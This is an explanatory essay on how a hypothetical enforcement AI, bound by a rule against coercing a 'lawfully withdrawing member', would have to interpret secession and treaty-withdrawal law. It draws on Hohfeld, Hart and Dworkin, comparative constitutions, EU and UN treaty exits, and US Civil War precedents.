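# When an AI must judge whether secession is lawful

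## What would an AI have to decide when a member tries to leave?

Secession is the departure of part of a state's territory and people to form a new state or join another. Withdrawal is the departure of a state from a treaty or an organisation of states. Exit here means either, where the difference does not matter. Exit disputes are unusual among legal disputes because each side may have its own courts, police and treasury, so a ruling by one side's judges may not settle the matter for the other. An enforcement AI is an AI system that carries out an authority's coercive measures, such as freezing accounts, closing borders or directing police. During an exit dispute, it would have to decide whether to act or hold back. Nobody has reported that such a system exists.

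This example is therefore invented. Member M votes to leave Union U. Turnout is 61%, and 54% of those who vote choose to leave, or about 33% of all electors. M's court holds that the exit is valid, but U's court holds that it is void, and no outside court has ruled. U's government orders its enforcement AI to freeze M's accounts, but a standing rule forbids the AI to coerce "a lawfully withdrawing member". In that respect it resembles the law-following AIs that O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe in *Law-Following AI*, which are agents designed to refuse illegal actions.

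Before an AI could decide whether a member is withdrawing lawfully, it would have to interpret the standing rule. The rule doesn't specify which law counts, or at what point a member that has voted to leave becomes a "withdrawing" one. "Lawfully" also has more than one meaning.

### Constitutional law and international law

Constitutional law sets up a state's institutions and divides authority among them. International law governs relations between states, which make it by treaty and custom. It includes a right of self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political status, but lawyers dispute which groups hold that right and what it entitles them to.

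If U is a federal state, M's exit is a secession. U's constitution then applies to what M's voters and parliament may do, and international law applies to, among other things, how other states may treat M afterwards. If U is an organisation of states, M's exit is a withdrawal, and the first text to read is the treaty that founded U. M's own constitution may also matter, because somebody in M needed the authority to give notice. The example deliberately leaves U's nature open, which exposes a gap in the standing rule. Its drafters wrote "withdrawing", so if U is a state, somebody must decide whether that word includes secession.

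An act can be lawful under one of these bodies of law and unlawful under the other. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, that is, without Canada's agreement, under the Canadian constitution and, as a separate question, under international law. The court answered no to both. It therefore did not need to answer a third question about which law should prevail if the two conflicted, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference re Quebec Secession* (2019) notes.

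The International Court of Justice found in *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence* (2010) that Kosovo's declaration of February 2008 did not violate international law. The judges considered only international law, so an AI would be making an elementary mistake if it used their finding to decide whether the declaration was valid under the constitution of the state that Kosovo was leaving.

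The two courts' rulings in the example may be compatible. If U's judges applied U's constitution while M's judges applied M's constitution or international law, each ruling could be correct under the law that court applied. The AI would need to know the courts' reasons as well as their results.

Agreement between the parties would remove most of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* classes Norway's negotiated exit from Sweden in 1905 as consensual, along with secession through a constitutional procedure. U has not agreed to M's exit. M's court might answer that U agreed in advance, in whatever text M relies on, but the dispute would then be about what that text means.

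### The acts that make up an exit

A member's exit usually involves several events, which can be months or years apart: a vote, a declaration of independence or a notice of withdrawal, the taking of control on the ground, and recognition, which is a state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state. Each involves different people. Assemblies declare independence, officials and police take control, and only other states can grant recognition.

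The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) distinguished operative facts from evidential ones in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, and the distinction helps to show what each of these acts does. Operative facts are enough, under the applicable rules, to change someone's legal position. For example, an offer and an acceptance help to create a contract. An evidential fact only gives some reason to infer another fact.

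The legal effect of M's referendum depends on U's law. If that law provides that a member leaves when a majority of its voters choose to, the vote takes legal effect and the count settles a great deal. If it has no such provision, the vote is good evidence of what M's people want but changes nothing under U's law. Canadian law falls in between. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate in good faith, but Quebec still could not declare independence on its own authority.

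An assembly may be free to declare secession without the declaration having any legal effect. Officials who occupy customs posts and collect taxes change who controls the territory, whether or not the law allows it. If that control lasts, lawyers call it effectivity, and courts and governments may later give it legal effect. An AI that looked only at control would treat a successful seizure as a lawful exit, while one that ignored control might keep treating the territory as a member long after most governments had stopped.

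The facts given for M end with a vote and two rulings. M has not declared independence, taken over a border post or gained recognition. One could reasonably say that it has only decided to withdraw. One could also say that a member begins to withdraw when its people vote to leave, and that a rule against coercing it would be useless if it took effect only after the accounts were frozen. The phrase "a lawfully withdrawing member" does not settle which reading is correct.

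### Four meanings of "lawful exit"

Hohfeld's main complaint was that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things and switch between them without noticing. Modern writers have kept his scheme with small changes of vocabulary, such as the "liberty" many now write for his "privilege". Applied to M, the scheme gives four meanings of "lawful exit".

| Meaning | M's position | U's position |
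|---|---|---|
| Liberty | M has no duty to stay | U has no claim that M stay |
| Claim-right | M has a claim that U not interfere | U has a duty to M not to interfere |
| Power | M can change its own legal status by its own act | U must live with the change, whether or not it agrees |
| Immunity | M's status is safe from change by U | U lacks the legal ability to change it |

Confusing a liberty with a claim-right is the mistake an AI is most likely to make here. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man, "Eat the salad, if you can", but don't promise to leave him alone. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who grips the dish so hard that he can't get at it doesn't wrong him either. Similarly, a member with only a liberty to leave breaches no duty by going, but the union breaches no duty by resisting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on secession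 makes the same point about moral rights. A group may be justified in seceding even if others, including the state it is leaving, have no obligation to let it. The finding that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law looks similarly limited, because it doesn't establish that others must allow the declaration to succeed.

A claim-right exists only where somebody else has a duty. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) is an employee's right to wages, which corresponds to the employer's duty to pay them. If U's founding treaty obliged all members to keep payments flowing to a departing member, M would have a claim-right that U not freeze its accounts. Each claim-right covers something specific, so a party can hold one without holding a closely related one. A clear vote in Quebec, for example, would give the province a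 claim that the rest of Canada negotiate, but not a claim that the rest of Canada let it leave.

A legal power is the ability to bring about a legal result. In Hohfeld's example, A writes to B offering to sell a piece of land, and once the letter arrives, B can bind both of them to the sale by posting an acceptance. An exit clause that takes effect on notice would give M such a power. This power differs from both the physical ability to leave and the liberty to leave. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but has a duty to Y not to. M might likewise have the power to end its membership by notice and also a duty, perhaps under a loan agreement with U, not to use that power before a certain date. If M used it before then, its exit would be legally effective, but M would have breached its duty to U.

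An immunity protects a party from other people's powers. For example, a sheriff with a court order may be able to sell some of a debtor's land but not the parcels that are exempt. In a union, an immunity against expulsion would protect a member from what happened to Singapore, which Malaysia expelled from its federation. M is trying to leave, so the useful immunity for M would be one that stopped U's parliament from cancelling M's notice or voting M back in afterwards.

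The effect of the standing rule depends on what its drafters meant by "lawfully". If they meant a claim-right, the rule only makes the AI respect a duty that U already has. If they meant a liberty, the rule does much more, because it gives M protection against the AI that M does not have against U's human officials. The drafters may have wanted that, given how quickly an automated system could freeze every account M holds, but the liberty reading requires that they did. The power reading fits poorly with the word "withdrawing", since a member that has fully exercised a power to leave is no longer a member.

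The two rulings, "valid" and "void", concern M's legal power to leave. When U's court calls the exit void, it denies that M's act had the legal effect M intended. This does not mean that M had a duty not to hold the vote, and even an unlawful exit does not by itself authorize force. An AI would therefore go beyond the ruling if it read "void" as "forbidden", or if it assumed that a forbidden exit must be stopped.

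### Unknown, disputed, or without an answer

Suppose somebody has settled all of this, and the rule refers to U's constitution, to the vote, and to M's power to leave. The AI may still be unable to say whether M is leaving lawfully, for three different kinds of reasons.

The question may have an answer that the AI does not know. For example, an old amendment to U's constitution might require the support of half of all electors, but nobody has entered it in the AI's database. M has the support of only 33%, so its exit fails, and the AI could establish this by finding the amendment.

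Competent interpreters may also disagree. Suppose the constitution, which everyone can read, allows a member to leave by "a majority of its people". M's court takes the phrase to mean a majority of those voting and finds that 54% chose to leave, while U's court takes it to mean a majority of those entitled to vote and finds that 33% did. No missing document would settle this, so the AI has to weigh the arguments or rely on somebody who has done so.

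The remaining possibility is legal indeterminacy, where the text, precedents and other legal material support both readings equally well, so there is no correct answer. An AI that declared one reading correct would be presenting its own choice as a legal finding.

Legal disagreement and legal indeterminacy look the same from outside, since both can lead respectable courts to opposite rulings. Legal philosophers have long argued about whether indeterminacy can be inferred from disagreement, and about how often the law is truly indeterminate.

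The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that some indeterminacy in rules is unavoidable. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but there are reasons for and against applying the word to roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and there is no settled convention for such cases. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. It arises partly from language and partly because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Canons of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they are themselves general rules in general words. Whoever applies the rule to a borderline case therefore has to make a choice that the rule does not determine, though it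 need not be arbitrary.

The AI's standing rule fits this account closely. A member that gives notice under an agreed procedure, and whose notice the union accepts, is clearly withdrawing lawfully, while an armed band that seizes one town hall is clearly not. M falls between these cases, and the drafters may never have considered how much disorder they would accept to avoid coercing a member with a respectable case. They could have avoided the problem by fixing a test in advance, such as 50% of votes cast, but Hart objects that this technique settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will be like.

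Hart insisted that most law guides people perfectly well without fresh decisions. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts how one of Hart's critics, the American jurist Lon Fuller, used a counterexample to argue that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome. On that view, even plain cases depend on some understanding of the rule's purpose.

Ronald Dworkin (1978) argued in *No Right Answer?* that hard cases generally have right answers, even when lawyers cannot agree on them. We do not know whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody concludes that there is no answer. Dworkin then imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and a contract signed on a Sunday. The word is vague, but the law need not be, because a statute's effect depends on more than the meaning of its words. One lawyer might argue that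 a vague statute changes the existing law only as far as the undisputed core of its language requires. Another might ask which reading best serves the principles that justify the statute. The first, cautious approach would give a definite result for the AI's rule, though a harsh and arguably foolish one. The rule would protect only members whose exit nobody contests, so M would lose.

Hart's point about canons seems to apply here, since lawyers disagree about which approach to use, and courts describe their approaches in terms as vague as "purpose". Dworkin answered that this is one more fact for the interpreter to take into account. He saw no good reason to assume that only provable propositions can be true, so he thought a legal question could have a right answer even if nobody could prove it to every reasonable lawyer. On his account, a legal proposition is true if it follows from the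 best justification of the law already settled. How good a justification is depends on how well it fits the existing legal materials and how sound it is as political morality.

The second part matters a good deal for exit because philosophers disagree about when a group may secede. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies as plebiscitary theories, a majority in a territory may take it out of the state without having suffered any injustice, provided they can govern it. Under remedial theories, they may do so only if they have suffered serious injustice. Two judges who accepted Dworkin's method and found the constitutional materials evenly balanced could reach opposite results about M because they held different theories of secession. Dworkin would say that at least one of them is mistaken. A follower of Hart would say that the judges had run out of law and were choosing,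 as conscientious legislators do. For a human judge, the difference may mostly affect how they describe their own decision. It matters more for an enforcement AI, because constitutions commonly give judges the authority to settle open questions, whereas U's government gave its AI only an order and a rule.

Neither view justifies an AI in treating the conflict between the two courts as proof that the law gives no answer. Hart distinguished a ruling's finality from its correctness. An official scorer's decision settles the result of a game, but it doesn't change the scoring rule, and the scorer can misapply that rule. Either M's court or U's court may likewise have misapplied the law.

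Dworkin allowed for real ties. He thought them so rare as to be "exotic" in a developed and complex legal system, because so much settled law is available to favour one justification over another. They are more likely in young systems with few settled rules, and in systems that regulate only a limited part of their members' conduct. A tie is therefore unlikely in a federal state with two centuries of case law, but plausible in a new union of states founded for trade, with little in its treaty about leaving. If U is of that kind, even Dworkin's theory leaves open the possibility that M's exit is neither lawful nor unlawful.

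## How often do constitutions and treaties say whether a member may leave?

Most constitutions contain nothing about secession, and the less a founding text contains about leaving, the more room M's court and U's court have to disagree. In *From Catalonia to California*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) used the Comparative Constitutions Project database to sort the constitutions of 190 countries as they stood in 2014. They found that 127 do not mention secession, 57 prohibit it and five permit it, which leaves one unaccounted for.

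These numbers depend heavily on the coding rule. Ginsburg and Versteeg count a constitution as permissive if it lets any part of the country leave, even if it sets conditions. Of the 57 prohibitions, 25 are explicit, such as Myanmar's rule that no part of its territory shall "ever secede from the Union". The other 32 are implicit. Some declare the nation indivisible, as Spain's constitution does, and others require the national legislature to approve any change of territory. All other constitutions count as silent. The five permissive constitutions are those of Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, St Kitts and Nevis, Sudan and Uzbekistan. Sudan's drafters wrote their clause for South Sudan, which left in 2011, so by 2014 only the other four clauses were still usable.

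In *Secession and the Prevalence of Both Militant Democracy and Eternity Clauses Worldwide* (2018), the legal scholar Rivka Weill rejected the common view that constitutions are mostly silent about secession. In *"We the Territorial People" and the Russia-Ukraine War* (2022), she put the share of countries that prohibit it at 79%, far above Ginsburg and Versteeg's 30%. Her sample covered more than 190 constitutions, according to Cardozo Law Review. That is about the same size as Ginsburg and Versteeg's, so most of the gap must come from what each survey treats as a prohibition. Weill stresses eternity clauses, which put a principle such as territorial integrity beyond amendment, and bans on secessionist political parties. Ginsburg and Versteeg mention 56 countries that ban parties threatening national unity or territory, but leave those bans out of their count. Adding all 56 to their 57 prohibitions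 would give at most 113 countries, or 59%, so party bans alone cannot explain the difference.

Clauses on changing the national territory may explain more of the difference between the counts. Doyle (2017), in *The Silent Constitution of Territory*, examined 189 constitutions and found that 31% assert territorial integrity, indivisibility or inalienability, while 41% provide some way of altering the territory. Finland, for example, requires a parliamentary vote and Burundi a referendum. Anyone who reads such a procedure as ruling out every other way of leaving will find many more prohibitions than Ginsburg and Versteeg did. Ukraine's constitution takes a lot of judgement to classify, because it makes the territory indivisible and forbids amendments that would violate this, yet also allows an all-Ukrainian referendum to alter the territory. Weill regards the referendum clause as a gentler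 way of blocking secession, since parliament would probably never call the vote and most Ukrainians would reject the proposal, but another coder might record it as a procedure for leaving.

An AI could therefore look up U's constitution in one of these datasets and still not know whether M may leave. A constitution's silence is particularly easy to misread as permission. Ginsburg and Versteeg describe the constitutions of the United States and Canada as silent, but each country's apex court (the highest court of a legal order on the question at hand) has held that a member cannot leave on its own authority.

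### Express clauses and their conditions

Article 39 of the *Constitution of Ethiopia* gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an "unconditional" right to secede but sets five conditions. The group's legislative council must approve the demand by a two-thirds majority. The federal government must organise a referendum within three years of receiving the council's decision, and a majority must vote to leave. The federal government must then transfer its powers to the council, and the two sides must divide their assets as the law prescribes. Three of these steps need the federal government's cooperation. If it never organised the referendum, it would breach the constitution, but the group would still be part of Ethiopia. In Hohfeld's terms, the group has a claim to a referendum but no power to leave by its own act.

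Article 39 also defines who holds the right, using criteria such as a common culture, a mutually intelligible language, a "common psychological make-up" and a mostly contiguous territory. These criteria leave borderline cases of the kind Hart described. The House of the Federation, a chamber in which the nations, nationalities and peoples have seats, decides disputes about the right. According to Ginsburg and Versteeg, the party that won Ethiopia's civil war in 1991 believed that the Oromo, the country's largest ethnic group, would not join a transitional government without a right to secede. No group has left under the clause, which Ginsburg and Versteeg attribute to the country's authoritarian politics.

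The clause for Nevis, the smaller island in the federation of St Kitts and Nevis, is far more exact. The Nevis Island Administration's *Separation of Nevis from Saint Christopher* sets out the clause, section 113, in full. A secession bill needs the support of two-thirds of the elected members of the island's assembly, and then two-thirds of all valid votes in a referendum on Nevis. The assembly must wait at least 90 days between the bill's introduction and its second reading, and it must receive a detailed proposal for the island's future constitution at least six months before the referendum.

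Nevis voted on secession on 10 August 1998, and 61.7% chose to leave. The proposal clearly failed despite this majority, because the constitution specified that it needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Lecours (2026), in *Saint Kitts and Nevis*, reports that no second referendum followed and that the issue has largely disappeared from the island's politics. He attributes this partly to the threshold, which is hard to reach when the island's two main parties oppose each other's initiatives, and partly to the federal government's better treatment of Nevis and the convergence of the two islands' economies.

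Section 113 also specifies who checks compliance. The president of the Nevis assembly certifies that the assembly and the voters have met the conditions, and no court may inquire into that certificate. This gives an enforcement AI a very simple test. The rule prevents litigation, but it requires the federation to trust an officer from the side that wants to leave.

The Soviet Union did the reverse, giving each republic the right "freely to secede" in Article 72 of its 1977 constitution but setting no procedure. Lithuania's parliament declared independence in March 1990. Within days the Congress of People's Deputies, the union's highest legislature, voted 1,463 to 94 to treat the declaration as invalid. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Law Still Applies, Restive Lithuania Told* reported that the resolution confirmed every republic's right to secede but held that no republic could use it until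 a law laid down the procedure. Less than a week later, Mikhail Gorbachev issued a decree ordering ministers and law-enforcement bodies to uphold Soviet law in Lithuania. *Gorbachev Responds to Lithuanian Sovereignty* reproduces the decree, which is fairly similar to the order that U's government gives its AI.

The *Law on Secession from the USSR* of 3 April 1990 set out the procedure. Two-thirds of all permanent residents entitled to vote had to support leaving, whether or not they turned out. In M, where turnout was 61%, even a unanimous vote would have failed this test. Autonomous regions inside a republic voted separately and could choose to stay in the union. A successful vote began a transition of up to five years, during which Soviet law still applied. In the last year, a tenth of the voters could force a second referendum, and the process lapsed unless two-thirds of the electorate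 again voted to leave. A republic that lost its first referendum had to wait ten years for another. Secession took effect only when the Congress of People's Deputies adopted a decision confirming that the process was complete.

The Baltic republics never went through that procedure. The Soviet leadership recognised their independence in September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow. Article 72 may still have had some effect. FindLaw's *Secession and the Future of Iraq* argues that it allowed Gorbachev to present himself as yielding to law rather than to insurrection.

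Montenegro's exit from its union with Serbia went better. The union's 2003 charter, which Ginsburg and Versteeg quote, allowed either member to begin leaving after three years and required a referendum, but did not fix a majority. Before the referendum of May 2006, the European Union brokered a threshold of 55% of votes cast. In the referendum, 55.5% voted to leave, and Serbia accepted the result. The charter's wording could easily have led to a dispute over what counts as a majority, like the one between M's court and U's court, but the parties avoided this by agreeing on the threshold before anyone knew which side it would favour.

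Ginsburg and Versteeg also found that a constitutional right to secede is correlated with a higher chance that the country will break up and with less violence when it does. Constitutional silence and implicit bans are correlated with more popular support for secession and more violence. Drafters tend to write secession clauses where a region is already restless, so the same unrest may explain both the clause and a later breakup. A model by Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional secession clauses*, suggests a plausible mechanism for the lower violence. They treated a federation as a repeated game among three players and found two stable outcomes. Either a disadvantaged member leaves and the others do not punish it, or it stays because they would punish it for leaving. Members may learn which outcome to expect even from a clause that nobody could enforce.

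### Scotland's negotiated route

Scotland has no secession clause. It held its 2014 referendum under an October 2012 agreement between the British and Scottish governments, after the UK Parliament approved an order temporarily giving the Scottish Parliament power to legislate for it. Both governments promised to respect the result. Turnout was 85%, 55% voted to stay, and the legality of the vote never became an issue.

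The agreement covered one referendum. When the Scottish Government wanted another without the UK Government's consent, its senior law officer asked the UK Supreme Court whether the Scottish Parliament could legislate for one on its own. The Scotland Act 1998, which created that parliament, bars it from making law that "relates to" the Union of Scotland and England. The law officer argued that the referendum would be advisory and so would change nothing in law. The court unanimously rejected this argument in November 2022, reasoning that a lawful vote on independence would have important political consequences for the Union whatever its legal effect. The bill therefore related to the Union, and the Scottish Parliament could not pass it. The court also rejected the Scottish National Party's argument from self-determination.

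The ruling clarified the Scottish Parliament's powers but left Scotland without a procedure it could start itself. Northern Ireland has a procedure under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, which requires the responsible British minister to call a referendum on Irish unification if a majority appears likely to vote for it. González Campañá describes the United Kingdom as treating secession in two slightly different ways within one legal order.

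That difference became a political dispute in 2026. In August the Scottish Government published a new independence bill after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had ruled out a second referendum (Holyrood, *Scottish Government publishes new independence bill*, 2026). In September Burnham told Parliament that a Northern Irish poll would be considered once public opinion had changed enough, and that it was "exactly the same situation in Scotland". Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, immediately wrote to him proposing to turn that principle into a legal mechanism (Scottish Government, *FM writes to PM on Scotland's right to decide*, 2026). In *When IndyRef2 is a question of law*, McWilliam (2026) objects that a constitutional right is not dependable if it rests on the changing language of individual prime ministers. A statute would help with that, but the Northern Irish one still leaves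 much to a minister's judgement, because it does not specify which polls or election results would make a majority "likely".

### Withdrawal from a treaty or a union of states

If U is an organisation of states, M's position is usually better, because many treaties let their members leave. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. There is no equivalent default rule for constitutions that don't say whether a member may leave.

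North Korea faced that presumption in 1997, when it announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of the treaty's parties, replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. They did not all agree, and in 2000 North Korea submitted a report as a party.

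Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union is the best-known clause that expressly allows a member to leave. A member state may decide to withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". It then notifies the European Council, which is made up of the members' heads of state or government, and the Union negotiates an agreement with it on the terms of departure. The EU treaties stop applying to the departing state when that agreement takes effect or, if there is none, two years after the notice. The European Council can extend the two years, but only unanimously and with the departing state's consent. The state need not give reasons, and the other members cannot keep it in by refusing to sign an agreement.

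A clause of this kind would clear up much of the confusion in M's case. M would be "withdrawing" from the day it gave notice until the treaties ceased to apply, and would keep a member's rights and duties during that period. On the facts given, M would not have started withdrawing.

Article 50 did not, however, say whether a state could revoke its notice to leave. Scottish politicians raised the question in the *Wightman* case, and Scotland's Court of Session referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's Council and Commission argued that a state could revoke its notice only with the European Council's unanimous consent. In December 2018 the court held that a state could do so alone, as long as no withdrawal agreement had entered into force and the negotiating period had not run out. It reasoned that if consent were required, the other members could force a state out against its will.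 The revocation had to be unequivocal and unconditional, and to follow a democratic process under the state's own constitution. The Union had a top court whose reading all the members accepted, so the question was settled within about two months of the referral.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has no court to rule on withdrawals. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the notice must describe those events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Other governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice. Some also questioned whether the events it cited were adequate, although the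 treaty leaves that decision to the withdrawing state. The treaty's later conferences avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a party. In 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the UN Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

More recent disputes have also been about notice periods and conditions for leaving. In January 2024 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the Economic Community of West African States immediately, although its treaty requires a year's notice. The organisation applied the notice period and treated them as members until January 2025. In September 2025 the same three governments announced an immediate withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, although its founding statute also requires a year's notice.

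The constitution of the World Health Organization has no exit clause, but the United States joined in 1948 under a resolution of Congress that reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it met its financial obligations for the year. It gave notice in January 2025 and declared a year later that it had left, with contributions still unpaid. Payment may have been a condition of leaving, or only a debt it still owes after leaving. This question resembles Hohfeld's about the landowner who sells in breach of a promise. An AI could easily date these exits where the treaty fixes a notice period and somebody has recorded the notice, but it would find it much harder to judge whether unpaid contributions prevent an exit.

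### Who checks a member's own constitutional requirements?

Under Article 50, a member's decision to leave is valid only if it complies with that member's constitution, but the article does not specify who judges whether it does. In Britain's case, the domestic courts did. Ministers planned to give notice after the 2016 referendum under the Crown's traditional power to make and end treaties. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, and others argued that only Parliament could authorise this, and in January 2017 the UK Supreme Court agreed by eight to three. It reasoned that leaving would remove a source of domestic law and rights that Parliament had created, and that ministers could not do that on their own. The referendum did not change this, because the statute that set it up gave its result no legal effect. The judges also held, unanimously, that the law did not require the consent of the devolved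 legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament passed an authorising act in March 2017, and the prime minister gave notice that month.

In South Africa, unlike in *Miller*, the government had already given notice when the court ruled. In October 2016, without first asking parliament, it notified the UN Secretary-General that South Africa was leaving the International Criminal Court, with effect after a year. The constitution requires parliament to approve such treaties before they bind the country, and in February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that it also requires parliament's approval before the executive withdraws from them. The court declared the notice invalid and ordered the government to revoke it, which the government did in March.

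In the Philippines, the Supreme Court ruled only after the country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court had taken effect. The president gave notice in March 2018, senators and others challenged him for acting without the Senate, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the petitions as moot, though it added that a president's discretion to leave treaties is not unlimited.

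In neither case did the UN Secretary-General examine the state's constitution before recording the notice. Outsiders have little reason to do so under international law. Under the Vienna Convention, a withdrawal notice signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. The convention lets a state disown its consent to join a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but it has no equivalent rule for withdrawal. A state may revoke its notice before it takes effect. After that, a domestic court may be unable to restore the state's membership even if it finds that the government acted unconstitutionally.

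If U's treaty had a clause like Article 50, M's court would be the natural authority on whether M had followed its own constitution, and U's court on whether M had given the notice the treaty requires.

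## What did the United States settle about leaving the Union?

The US Constitution has no clause on leaving the Union, so federal officials had no procedure to follow when South Carolina prepared to secede in late 1860. Abraham Lincoln, whose party opposed the spread of slavery into new territories, won the presidential election on 6 November, and South Carolina's legislature responded by calling a convention to take the state out of the Union. On 17 November President James Buchanan, who had four months left in office, asked his attorney general, Jeremiah Black, what he could lawfully do if a state resisted federal law.

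### Unlawful exit and lawful force

Black answered three days later that the president could collect customs duties, from a ship in the harbour if he lost the custom house, and could defend or retake federal forts. He could also send troops to help federal judges and marshals when resistance was too strong for them. But if those officials had all resigned, the troops would have nobody to help, and sending them would amount to making war on the inhabitants.

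Black's opinion left open whether a state had a right to leave. He told Buchanan that the president's duty was the same whether the departure was a constitutional right or a revolution. Either way, the president could not recognise the state's independence or release it from its obligations, and he should carry on as before until law or force changed the situation. The historian Frederick Blue (2000), in *Black, Jeremiah Sullivan*, reports that Black at first believed in a right to secede but backed away from endorsing it. Blue also says the opinion argued that secession was unconstitutional, which goes further than Black's text.

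The enforcement AI in M's case can only partly follow Black, who worked out which measures the law permitted without ruling on the exit itself. If no law authorises the freeze on M's accounts, the AI can refuse the order on that ground alone. If some law does authorise it, the AI's standing rule still requires it to decide whether M is leaving lawfully.

Black also doubted that Congress could make war on a state. He read the power to declare war as covering foreign enemies, and the power to suppress insurrections as covering revolts against a state that asked for help. He thought that if Congress attacked a state anyway, the attack would in effect expel that state from the Union.

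In his *Fourth Annual Message* to Congress on 3 December, Buchanan argued that the Constitution gave states no right to secede. He said that nobody in the ratification debates had suggested such a right, even though it would have decisively answered those who feared for the states' rights. The earlier Articles of Confederation had declared the Union perpetual, and the Constitution's preamble promised a "more perfect" one. The Constitution also gave the federal government an army, a treasury and authority over individual citizens, which he thought made no sense for an association that any member could dissolve. He concluded that secession was "neither more nor less than revolution", which oppression might justify but the Constitution did not authorize.

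Buchanan then denied that Congress could force a state to stay. The Constitution did not list this power, and the convention that drafted it had shelved a proposal to allow force against a "delinquent State". James Madison had objected that using force would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. Buchanan also argued that an army might conquer a state but could not make its people elect senators. He still intended to collect customs duties and keep the federal forts in South Carolina, whose commander had orders to act only in defence.

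Buchanan thought that a seceding state broke its obligations, but that the Constitution ruled out one remedy, war. According to Blue, cynics summed up his administration's position as "You cannot do it, but we cannot stop you if you do." The joke was fair as politics, but the position is consistent, because many legal duties come with limited remedies. For example, a landlord can sue a tenant for unpaid rent but usually can't break in and take the furniture.

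Lincoln, in his *First Inaugural Address* of 4 March 1861, agreed with Buchanan that secession was unlawful. He argued that no proper government had ever provided for its own termination, so perpetuity was implied even when unwritten. Even if the Union were only a contract among the states, he said, one party could break it, but all of them would have to agree to rescind it. He also traced the Union back to 1774, before independence and the Constitution. He concluded that no state could leave "upon its own mere motion" and that the ordinances of secession were legally void.

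Lincoln drew a different conclusion from this about force. If the ordinances were void, the Union was unbroken, and his oath required him to execute its laws in every state. Those who violently resisted were insurgents, whatever their state's convention had voted. This avoided Buchanan's objection to making war on a state, because on Lincoln's account the government would be enforcing its laws against individuals. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether an organised government that controls a whole state can be treated as a large number of lawbreakers. Lincoln's description fits the legal theory better, although the fighting would look more like the war on a state that Buchanan described.

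At first the two presidents' policies hardly differed. Lincoln promised to hold federal property and collect duties, but otherwise to use no force. He would even leave federal offices vacant where local hostility kept residents from filling them, although he thought the government might have a strict legal right to fill them. His restraint ended after South Carolina's forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln explained that he had called out 75,000 militia, closed the insurgents' ports and then enlarged the regular army and navy. He defended the first two steps as strictly legal, but said he had taken the later ones "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. Lincoln was certain that secession was void, but he did not treat its illegality as settling which measures he could take against it.

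In the July message, Lincoln also made his sharpest attack on the right to secede, calling it an "ingenious sophism". He argued that no state had ever existed as a state outside the Union, so none had brought in any sovereignty to take back. Texas was a difficult case for this argument because it had been an independent republic, and Lincoln could only reply that nobody had called it a "State" then. In a later and more persuasive passage, reproduced in *Today in History*, he turned to the seceding states' own new constitution. If they had kept a right of secession in it, they would have to let their own members leave whenever it suited them, for instance to escape debts. If they had dropped the right, they had conceded that it did not belong in a constitution.

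A finding that M's exit was void would remove the standing rule's protection, but U's government would still need a law that allowed it to freeze accounts. Whose accounts it froze would also matter. Freezing the accounts of an official who had pocketed U's customs revenue would resemble the law enforcement Lincoln described, while freezing everything M owns would look much more like coercing a member, which Buchanan could find no authority to do.

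Whether force is wise is another question. A commentary from the period in the American Historical Association's *The Question of Force* held that the administration had to protect federal property and could not recognise any state as out of the Union. It left Congress and the people to decide whether force could preserve the Union and whether a Union preserved that way would be worth having.

### A dispute over bonds

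The question of secession reached the Supreme Court in *Texas v. White* (1869), four years after the Confederate armies surrendered. The case arose from a dispute over bonds. In 1851 the United States had given Texas $5 million in bonds to settle its boundary claims, and a Texas law barred anyone from using a bond until the state's governor had endorsed it. In January 1862 the state's Confederate legislature repealed that law and let a military board sell the remaining bonds to pay for the war. Three years later the board agreed to sell bonds to White and Chiles in return for medicines and cotton cards (tools for combing fibre). It handed over 135 bonds, but Texas never received the goods, which Chiles said disbanded troops had destroyed on the way.

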